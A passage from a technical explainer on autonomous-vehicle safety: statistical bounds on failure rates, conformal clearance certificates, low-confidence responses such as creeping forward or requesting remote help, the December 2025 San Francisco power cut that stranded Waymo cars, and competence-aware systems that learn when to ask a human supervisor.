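The errors that matter most are also the hardest to measure. If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

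$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This formula gives the earlier figures of a failure rate of at most 3% after 100 clean runs, and about 30,000 clean trials to support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Bouton and colleagues' left-turn controller had 10,000 clean runs, which supports a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000.

The numbers get worse as soon as something goes wrong.

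| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

An engineer who plans for 30,000 trials and sees one failure has to run at least 17,000 more without another failure. Strictly, the engineer should set this rule in advance, because extending a test until it passes has the same problem as Pocock's repeated analyses.

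It is tempting to reach 30,000 by counting camera frames. A car that records ten frames a second gets there in 50 minutes. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so each new one adds hardly any evidence. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases that correlated data are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of frames in each drive and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same drive. Suppose the 30,000 frames come from five drives of ten minutes each.

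| Correlation $\rho$ | Independent cases | Approximate upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | about 490 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | about 50 | 6% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

The last row uses the exact formula because $3/n$ is too crude for only five cases. Even a correlation of 0.01 removes more than 98% of the apparent evidence. Treating each whole drive as one trial is safest, which means 30,000 drives.

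Drives by different cars are not fully independent, because the cars run the same software and may meet the same roadworks. NHTSA's summer filing on Waymo gives dates for 13 incidents, 12 of which happened on two days. One car in Phoenix drove into a construction zone on 11 April, five did so on 19 April, and seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. If failures cluster like this, thousands of trips without incident in an ordinary week are weak evidence of how the cars will handle the next unusual closure.

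A software update also means that evidence of safety has to be collected again, at least for whatever the update changed. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers only software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, safe encounters with school buses before August, however many, were not evidence about the September software. NHTSA is now investigating whether the repair worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair.

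Simulation can greatly reduce the number of trials by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose that all the risk comes from cyclists who emerge from behind parked vans, and that this happens in one crossing in 1,000. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then only requires a failure rate below 10% in those crossings, which 30 clean simulated runs are enough to support. This works only if the simulated cyclists behave like real ones and the other 999 crossings are free of risk. The second condition fails if the list of dangerous scenarios is incomplete, and a list written before 2026 might not have included a rolling roadblock by the highway patrol.

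### A proposer and a judge with the same blind spot

In most of the designs described so far, a controller computes its proposal and its score from the same list of detected objects. If that list omits a pedestrian in dark clothing, neither the value of "proceed" nor its score falls, as with some of the zero-risk trajectories from Li and colleagues' planner.

When a controller misses a pedestrian, rescaling can't correct the confidence score of its proposed action, because the inputs are identical to those for an empty road. At best, rescaling can lower the score for every apparently empty road by the average frequency of missed pedestrians. The scores would then be accurate on average, but they still wouldn't distinguish a junction with a missed pedestrian from an empty one.

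The test data may have the same gap. Engineers often label outcomes using recordings that the car's own perception software has processed. If the software missed a pedestrian and the car passed ten centimetres from them, the processed recording shows an empty road and the engineer marks "proceed" as correct. A reliability diagram based on this data can look perfect. To find the error, someone has to compare the processed recording with a source that doesn't depend on that software, such as a person watching the video, a roadside sensor or a collision report.

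On the road, the corresponding remedy is a check that uses different sensors or a different model. Suppose the cameras miss one pedestrian in 100 and the laser scanner misses one in 50. If the misses are independent, both fail for one pedestrian in 5,000. But suppose a parked van hides the pedestrian from both in one encounter in 200, and these cases are already included in the two miss rates. The chance that both fail is then about one in 197, roughly 25 times as high. The van causes nearly all of these joint failures, so a third sensor on the same roof would hardly reduce them, but a sensor on a lamp post across the street might see the pedestrian.

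Two neural networks with different designs will also make similar mistakes if they were trained on images from the same cities, labelled by the same people. Comparing them on cases where one is wrong is more informative than comparing their overall accuracy. If the second network is right 98% of the time overall but only 40% of the time when the first is wrong, it catches only 40% of the first one's errors.

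Some designers therefore make the check as unlike the planner as possible. A simple monitor can take raw distance measurements and brake for anything solid within the car's stopping distance, without identifying it. It would brake for the pedestrian in dark clothing if the laser scanner got a reflection. It would also brake for some harmless things, such as thick spray or a drifting plastic bag. Because it checks only for obstacles, it cannot tell whether the car is following traffic rules, and it would approve a move into a closed lane, which is often the emptiest lane on the freeway.

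A useful check for closed lanes needs information that the sensors don't have. After the incidents of spring 2026, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and expanded what its remote assistance staff could do when a car entered one. A car can learn of a closure from a schedule even if it misreads every cone, but the schedule won't include unplanned closures, such as police slowing the traffic on Highway 280.

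Safety standards for automated driving require developers to demonstrate any independence they claim. ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, lets designers split a demanding safety requirement between two components only if they show that the components are sufficiently independent, and it requires an analysis of failures that could affect both. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a camera works as designed but can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers have to search for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones nobody has yet identified, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

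UL 4600, a standard for evaluating vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. It also requires developers to keep checking whether the argument's assumptions hold once the vehicles are in service. None of the three sets a maximum calibration error or a minimum confidence score. A developer may use a calibrated score as evidence, but must then justify the definition of "correct", the choice of test data and the claim that those data represent the roads where the car will drive.

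### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction replaces the score with a bound that holds at a chosen frequency. It sets the bound using the size of past errors and doesn't require the underlying predictions to be accurate. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) apply it to clearance, the smallest gap between the car and any other road user over the next four seconds. Negative clearance means the two overlap.

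The method has five steps.

1. A planner proposes 15 trajectories and a fixed rule selects one.
2. The system predicts the clearance of the selected trajectory, $\hat m$, from where it expects other road users to go.
3. Afterwards, the recorded movements of the other road users give the actual clearance. The error is the prediction minus the actual value, so a large error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
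4. Chang and Ahmed rank the errors from $n$ past driving sessions and take the one in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\eta)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the correction $\hat q$. Here $\eta$ is the failure rate they are willing to accept.
5. In a new session, the certified clearance is $\hat m-\hat q$.

With 150 sessions and an accepted failure rate of 10%, $k$ is 136. If the new session resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 151 positions among them, so the chance that it is no larger than the 136th smallest old error is at least 136/151, or just over 90%. This holds regardless of how the predictor works. A correction of 1.43 metres reduces a predicted clearance of 2 metres to a certified 0.57 metres. A predicted clearance of 1 metre falls to −0.43 metres, so the trajectory gets no certificate.

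The bound has to apply to the real distance between two vehicles at any angle. Chang and Ahmed therefore treat each road user as a rectangle, measure the gaps along the car's length and across its width, and use a slight underestimate of the larger gap. This estimate never exceeds the true distance between the rectangles, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the true distance.

Measuring errors only on the selected trajectory accounts for the bias from choosing the highest-scoring candidate, which averaging errors over all 15 candidates would understate. But the certificate applies only to the predictor, candidates and selection rule used in calibration, so changing any of them means calibrating again. A different selection rule can change most of the choices. Chang and Ahmed's rule, which screens trajectories for clearance before considering progress, disagreed with the planner's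 own rule in about 90% of 300 sessions.

The method calibrates on whole driving sessions, which avoids the mistake of counting each frame as a separate unit. If a session contains many decisions, the method keeps only the largest error. The bound then holds for all the decisions at once, however they depend on each other. In the experiment, each session contributed a single decision. A real drive contains thousands, so its largest error would usually be bigger and the correction would have to grow.

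Chang and Ahmed used 100 recorded sessions each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, taken from the nuPlan benchmark. They calibrated on half of the sessions and tested on the rest. The table compares two ways of predicting clearance. One uses a single forecast of everyone's movements. The other samples many forecasts and averages the worst 10% of the resulting clearances, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

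| Prediction | Target | Correction | Bound held | Trajectories certified | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% of forecasts | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% of forecasts | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

The bound held at least as often as guaranteed in every case. A better prediction made the guarantee much more useful, though no stronger. With the single forecast and a 95% target, the correction is nearly the width of a traffic lane, and most trajectories get no certificate.

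A certificate here means only that the bound is zero or more, so a car that misses a cyclist by five centimetres still meets that condition. Designers can require a larger gap, but fewer trajectories will then be certified. A certificate is false if the certified trajectory overlapped with someone. The second row had three false certificates in 150 sessions, and based on the earlier table, the true rate could be about 5%.

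The guarantee is also easy to misread because it limits the share of all sessions in which a trajectory is certified but unsafe, not the share of certified trajectories that are unsafe. If a system certifies 20% of sessions and half of those certificates are false, false certificates make up 10% of all sessions, so the 90% guarantee still holds. The measured rate was far lower, with three false certificates among 131, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that rate.

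The guarantee also does not hold for each group. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the single forecast needed a correction of 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. A pooled correction of 1.43 metres is probably too small for Singapore and needlessly large for Pittsburgh. The scores by day and night have the same problem. Each city had only 50 calibration sessions, so the fifth-largest error set its correction, and a few bad predictions account for Singapore's high figure. The corrections for the CVaR prediction varied much less between cities, from about 0.02 to 0.24 metres.

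Rare failures are as expensive here as elsewhere. With $n$ sessions, the lowest failure rate for which the method gives a finite correction is $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.7% for 150 sessions. A rate of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 sessions, and the single worst of them would then set the correction. (This is fewer than 30,000 because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, not a statement made with 95% confidence about the one at hand.)

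The method handles some omissions well. The predictor considered at most 12 moving road users, but the actual clearance included every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in the recording. Road users the predictor ignored therefore increased both the errors and the correction. Anyone missing from the recording had no effect on either. The argument also requires new sessions to resemble the 150 old ones, and a freeway with a lane closed by cones may not resemble any of them.

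Finally, the recorded road users didn't react to the selected trajectory, because they were responding to the car that made the recording. Chang and Ahmed separately simulated 50 scenarios in which the car followed its own choices and replanned as it drove. A simplified rule overrode the planner only if the planner's chosen trajectory had a negative predicted clearance and a higher-clearance alternative was available. It kept the planner's choice in 93.2% of 5,409 steps. The average minimum clearance rose from 1.22 to 1.24 metres, which could be chance, and the collision results didn't change. The rule used no conformal correction, so the guarantee didn't apply to it. To extend the guarantee to continuous driving, engineers would have to calibrate the complete driving system on whole drives, including the effects of each decision on the next.

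## What should the vehicle do when its confidence is low?

A low score can rule out an action, but a car on the road still has to do something. Every alternative has drawbacks and is dangerous in some circumstances.

| Response | Main cost | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Delay for the car and everyone behind it | Inside a junction or on a fast road |
| Advance (creep forward) | A slower crossing | When the front of the car enters a lane before the sensors can see along it |
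| Signal an intention by moving | Possible confusion | When another driver misreads the movement |
| Pull over | An interrupted journey | When there is no clear space, or the car can't see well enough to reach one |
| Hand control to a person on board | The person has to stay alert and able to drive | When the hazard is only seconds away |
| Ask a remote person | Staff time and a wait | When the car can't wait safely where it is, or has no connection |

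### Creeping forward to see more

Nissan's "advance" action lets a car edge forward when it can't yet determine whether to stop or proceed. The claims of *Risk aware executor with action set recommendations* specify a cautious distance and a cautious speed for this action.

An "advance" of a few inches can make a large difference at a blind corner. Suppose a building hides the lane cross traffic will come from. The building's corner is 2 metres to the side of the car's roof sensor, the centre of the cross lane is 3 metres beyond the corner, and the front bumper is 2 metres ahead of the sensor.

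| Distance from the sensor to the corner | Length of cross lane in view | Position of the front bumper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 5 m | 1.5 m short of the lane |
| 1 m | 8 m | 0.5 m short of the lane |
| 0.5 m | 14 m | At the edge of the lane |
| 0.25 m | 26 m | 0.25 m inside the lane |

The last 25 centimetres of movement extend the view more than all the rest, but they also put the bumper in the path of cross traffic. Even the best view in the table is slightly shorter than the 28 metres that a vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second needs to stop. A sensor on the front bumper would give the same view before the car entered the lane.

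Nissan and its partners also applied for a patent on controllers that propose such movements themselves (Wray, Witwicki and colleagues, 2020, *Orientation-Adjust Actions for Autonomous Vehicle Operational Management*, US 2020/0005645). If an uncertainty value for the traffic situation exceeds a threshold, the controller proposes an "orientation-adjust" action, which is meant to reduce the uncertainty. Otherwise, it proposes "proceed" or "stop".

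"Stop" is therefore a confident decision in this design. The yielding car example illustrates this if we use the entropy of the belief as the uncertainty value and an invented threshold of 0.1. Before any report, the belief that the other driver will yield is 0.70 and the entropy is 0.61, so the car edges forward. After two reports of slowing, the entropy is 0.04 and the car proceeds. If the evidence instead lowered the belief to 0.01, the entropy would be 0.06 and the car would stop, because the belief that the other driver won't yield would be 0.99.

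The claims cover uncertainty about a hidden area, about what another road user will do, and about what others expect the car to do. In the last case, the car can change its direction or speed to show what it intends. While adjusting, it stays within a maximum creeping speed as it nears the boundary where someone else may have right of way. It then brakes and stops at that boundary. This keeps it out of other vehicles' paths, but at some blind corners the car reaches the boundary before it can see around the corner, so it needs another way to resolve the uncertainty. The claims give no number for the threshold.

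### When the car can't wait where it is

A car that stops in a traffic lane may be safe from whatever confused it but still be a hazard to others. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, calls the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. If a car pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify it as level 3, which relies on a person as a fallback, instead of level 4, which doesn't.

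Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but the car must be able to sense its surroundings to do it. For example, a car with mud on its right-hand camera may have to cross a cycle lane on that side to reach the kerb. It has to start pulling over while its sensors still work well enough for it to finish.

Handing control to a person on board takes time. If someone needs six seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 90 metres in that time. The delay may be acceptable when snow gradually hides the lane markings, which is one of Nissan's examples, but a handover is too slow when a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. A robotaxi passenger may also be asleep, drunk or unable to drive.

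### Asking a remote person

Google's patent *Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* (US 9,465,388; Fairfield and Herbach, 2016) describes a car that monitors its confidence in its current way of driving and requests assistance when that confidence falls below a fixed threshold. According to the claims, the car can detect low confidence when it is unsure of its position, can't identify an object, receives a warning from a sensor, or has been unable to move for a certain time. The claims don't give a value for the threshold.

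The request includes sensor data and several proposed ways to continue. The remote assistant sees the car's reconstruction of the scene and live video, then selects one of the proposals. A passenger can also answer the request, which is much less demanding than taking over the driving.

The remote assistant's screen can show how old the data is. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second moves 15 metres during a one-second delay, so the assistant can judge more reliably whether a road is closed than whether a gap in traffic is safe.

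The remote assistant's answer can also change the car's level of caution, which the patent defines as the certainty the car requires before it acts. The assistant can therefore lower this threshold. Doing so may free a car that is stuck for no good reason, but it gives control of a safety limit to someone who sees the scene through cameras and after a delay.

A stricter threshold prevents errors by making the cars send more requests. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 crossings with calibrated scores. If the cars acted alone, errors would occur in 8 of the 8,000 crossings that score above 0.99, 30 of the 1,500 between 0.95 and 0.99, 40 of the 400 between 0.80 and 0.95, and 40 of the 100 below 0.80.

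| Threshold | Requests | Errors when acting alone | Error rate when acting alone | Total errors if remote staff are wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 118 | 1.2% | 118 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 78 | 0.8% | 79 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 38 | 0.4% | 43 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 28 |

The first 100 requests to remote staff prevent about 39 errors, while the last 1,500 prevent only 15. Requests reduce errors only where the staff are more accurate than the cars. The cars are wrong in 2% of the last 1,500 cases, so if the staff were wrong equally often, those requests would prevent no errors.

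The table also assumes that somebody answers promptly. According to Nissan's patent, a remote operator may take a long time to respond, the car may obstruct traffic while it waits, and more requests require more operators.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Videos showed Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

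Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, says that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally ask for a "confirmation check". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

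Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

The figure of 7,000 shows that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but Waymo did not say how many requests the cars made or how many cars stalled, and it gave no waiting times. It also has not published any score or threshold behind the requests. A low confidence score may have triggered them, or the software may have had a rule to send them at certain kinds of junction.

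Requests for help rise together when one cause affects a whole fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote assistants, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On an ordinary day, each car has a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute. If the cars ask independently, about 10 requests arrive each minute on average, and more than 20 arrive in fewer than one minute in 500.

Now suppose that a power cut raises the chance to 5% for every car that isn't already waiting. About 50 requests arrive in the first minute, and after ten minutes about 240 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at about 600 cars, because the other 400 send only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each car then waits about half an hour for an answer. With 40 assistants the wait would be about five minutes, and with 50 the staff could roughly keep up.

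Stalled cars can lengthen the queue of requests for help. Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a blocked car also sends a request for help after standing still for a set time, as in Google's patent, each unanswered request can cause several more. Staff may then have to free the car at the front of a jam before the cars behind it, which is hard in a system that treats every car as independent.

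Smith also speculated that the power cut could have disrupted wireless communication, or that the cars could have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits another of Smith's suggestions, that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than its staff can handle.

### What changed after the power cut

Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. Such checks cause little delay when a small fleet gets answers within seconds, but the delay grows with the length of the queue. In the earlier yielding-car example, the threshold for going fell from 0.989 to 0.792 when waiting meant being stranded in the junction. A threshold chosen for short waits will therefore be too strict when the waits are long. But lowering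 it during a power cut would mean accepting more errors at junctions that are more dangerous than usual.

The company is also giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This can raise a car's confidence without lowering the threshold. Suppose a camera shows a signal with no light on. Either the signal has lost power or the car has failed to detect a lit lamp, perhaps because of low sun. If one signal in 10,000 is without power on an ordinary day and the car misses a lit lamp one time in 1,000, the probability that the signal has lost power is only about 9%. If the car has data showing that nine in ten signals in the district have no power, the probability rises to more than 99.9%. The car still has to predict whether other drivers will stop.

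Waymo also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had already completed.

Outside experts wanted more than software updates. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. Both said operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. This fits the queue example, in which a rate of requests per car that is harmless with 100 cars overwhelms the same staff with 1,000.

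California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission looked into the incident. The department said it was drafting rules to ensure that remote drivers met high standards, including for responsiveness.

After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). DiFeliciantonio (*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026) attributes the public scrutiny to both the holiday jams and the malfunctions during the power cut. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill to stop autonomous vehicles from impeding emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker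 targets robotaxis*, 2026).

A California law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). In the queue example, a car that stopped in front of a fire engine would get its answer at about the time the penalty began to apply. Another California law, AB 1777, lets police cite manufacturers for traffic violations and requires emergency geofencing, which keeps cars out of a marked area (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026).

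An operator can also pause service before its cars start requesting help. In November 2026, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). A pause leaves passengers without rides, but cars in a depot don't block junctions or add to the queue of requests.

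### Learning when to ask

A fixed threshold doesn't reflect how people usually answer. If remote staff approve almost every request to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, most of those requests are unnecessary. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, developed a system that learns from such answers. The team includes all three inventors of Nissan's 2017 patent.

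For each action, the system also chooses how much to involve a person:

- with no autonomy, the person performs the action;
- with verified autonomy, the system asks for approval first;
- with supervised autonomy, the system acts while a person watches and can override it;
- with unsupervised autonomy, the system acts alone.

The system uses past approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how the person will respond in each situation. Its "competence" for action $a$ in state $s$ is the level $l$ with the lowest expected cost,

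$$\chi(s,a)=\arg\min_{l} Q\big(s,(a,l);\lambda\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the person's true pattern of responses and $Q$ is now a total cost instead of a reward. The system has to get permission before it tries a level that it isn't yet allowed to use.

Competence in this sense is a property of the car and its supervisor together. A capable car has low competence if its supervisor distrusts it and keeps overriding it, while a car whose supervisor approves everything without looking will learn to act alone where it shouldn't.

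Basich and colleagues tested the system on a simulated car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. The car could ask for approval before it left its own lane. Once it was in the oncoming lane, it was no longer safe to stop and wait for an answer, so it had to act under supervision or hand over control. The car therefore has to ask for help before it commits to the manoeuvre.

The system chose the optimal level in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 responses from the person, most of them in the first 20 runs. It had visited the remaining states rarely or never. By the end, it passed the obstruction with no supervision. In a separate test, a delivery robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first run and for none by the hundredth.

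These figures show that the system quickly learns what a person will allow, but they don't measure safety. Even 60 approvals in a row for the same action would be consistent with a refusal rate of up to 5%, and the car's responses were spread over many states.

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on a simulated road network based on Amherst, Massachusetts. The test assigned a cost of 1 unit to supervision, 10 more to an override, and 10 to full manual control. If a person overrides an action with probability $q$, supervision has an expected cost of $1+10q$, which is lower than the cost of manual control when $q$ is below 0.9.

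That limit is so high because an override in this simulation only adds work for the person and never comes too late. If one override in 100 came too late and caused a crash costing 10,000, the average override would cost 110, and manual control would cost less whenever $q$ exceeded about 8%.

On a fixed route, the system needed fewer than 40 responses from a simulated person to do much better than a car that always drove under supervision. It eventually chose the most efficient level in every state it could reach, but it needed about twice as many responses when the person was only 80% consistent. It also learned to plan routes that avoided places with many pedestrians, blocked views or single-lane roads. Taking another road is often a good response to low confidence, but it works only if the car can predict the difficulty before reaching it.

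A person's consistent decisions can seem random to a system that lacks the information they are based on. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that judges crosswalks only by the number of nearby vehicles, while its supervisor also considers visibility, the time of day and the weather. The supervisor may approve one crossing and refuse another that looks identical to the robot.

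The team's remedy is to look for situations in which a person's responses are hard to predict, then test whether data the system has but doesn't yet use would explain them. For instance, a robot might get approval at half of all closed doors. If it adds the size of the door to its model, it may find that the person always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones. In simulation, the extended system identified the features the person was using and completed its deliveries more efficiently. It can't find a feature that no sensor records, such as black ice, but it can still obey the person's restriction without knowing the reason.

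A system trained this way would probably have learned to request help less often at dark signals, but it could still have failed in the San Francisco power cut. The experiments don't model delays in reaching a person, and the penalty for requesting help doesn't depend on how many other cars need it. Engineers would have to add the length of the queue for help to the model, or to an executor like Nissan's later one, which already checks whether a remote operator is available.
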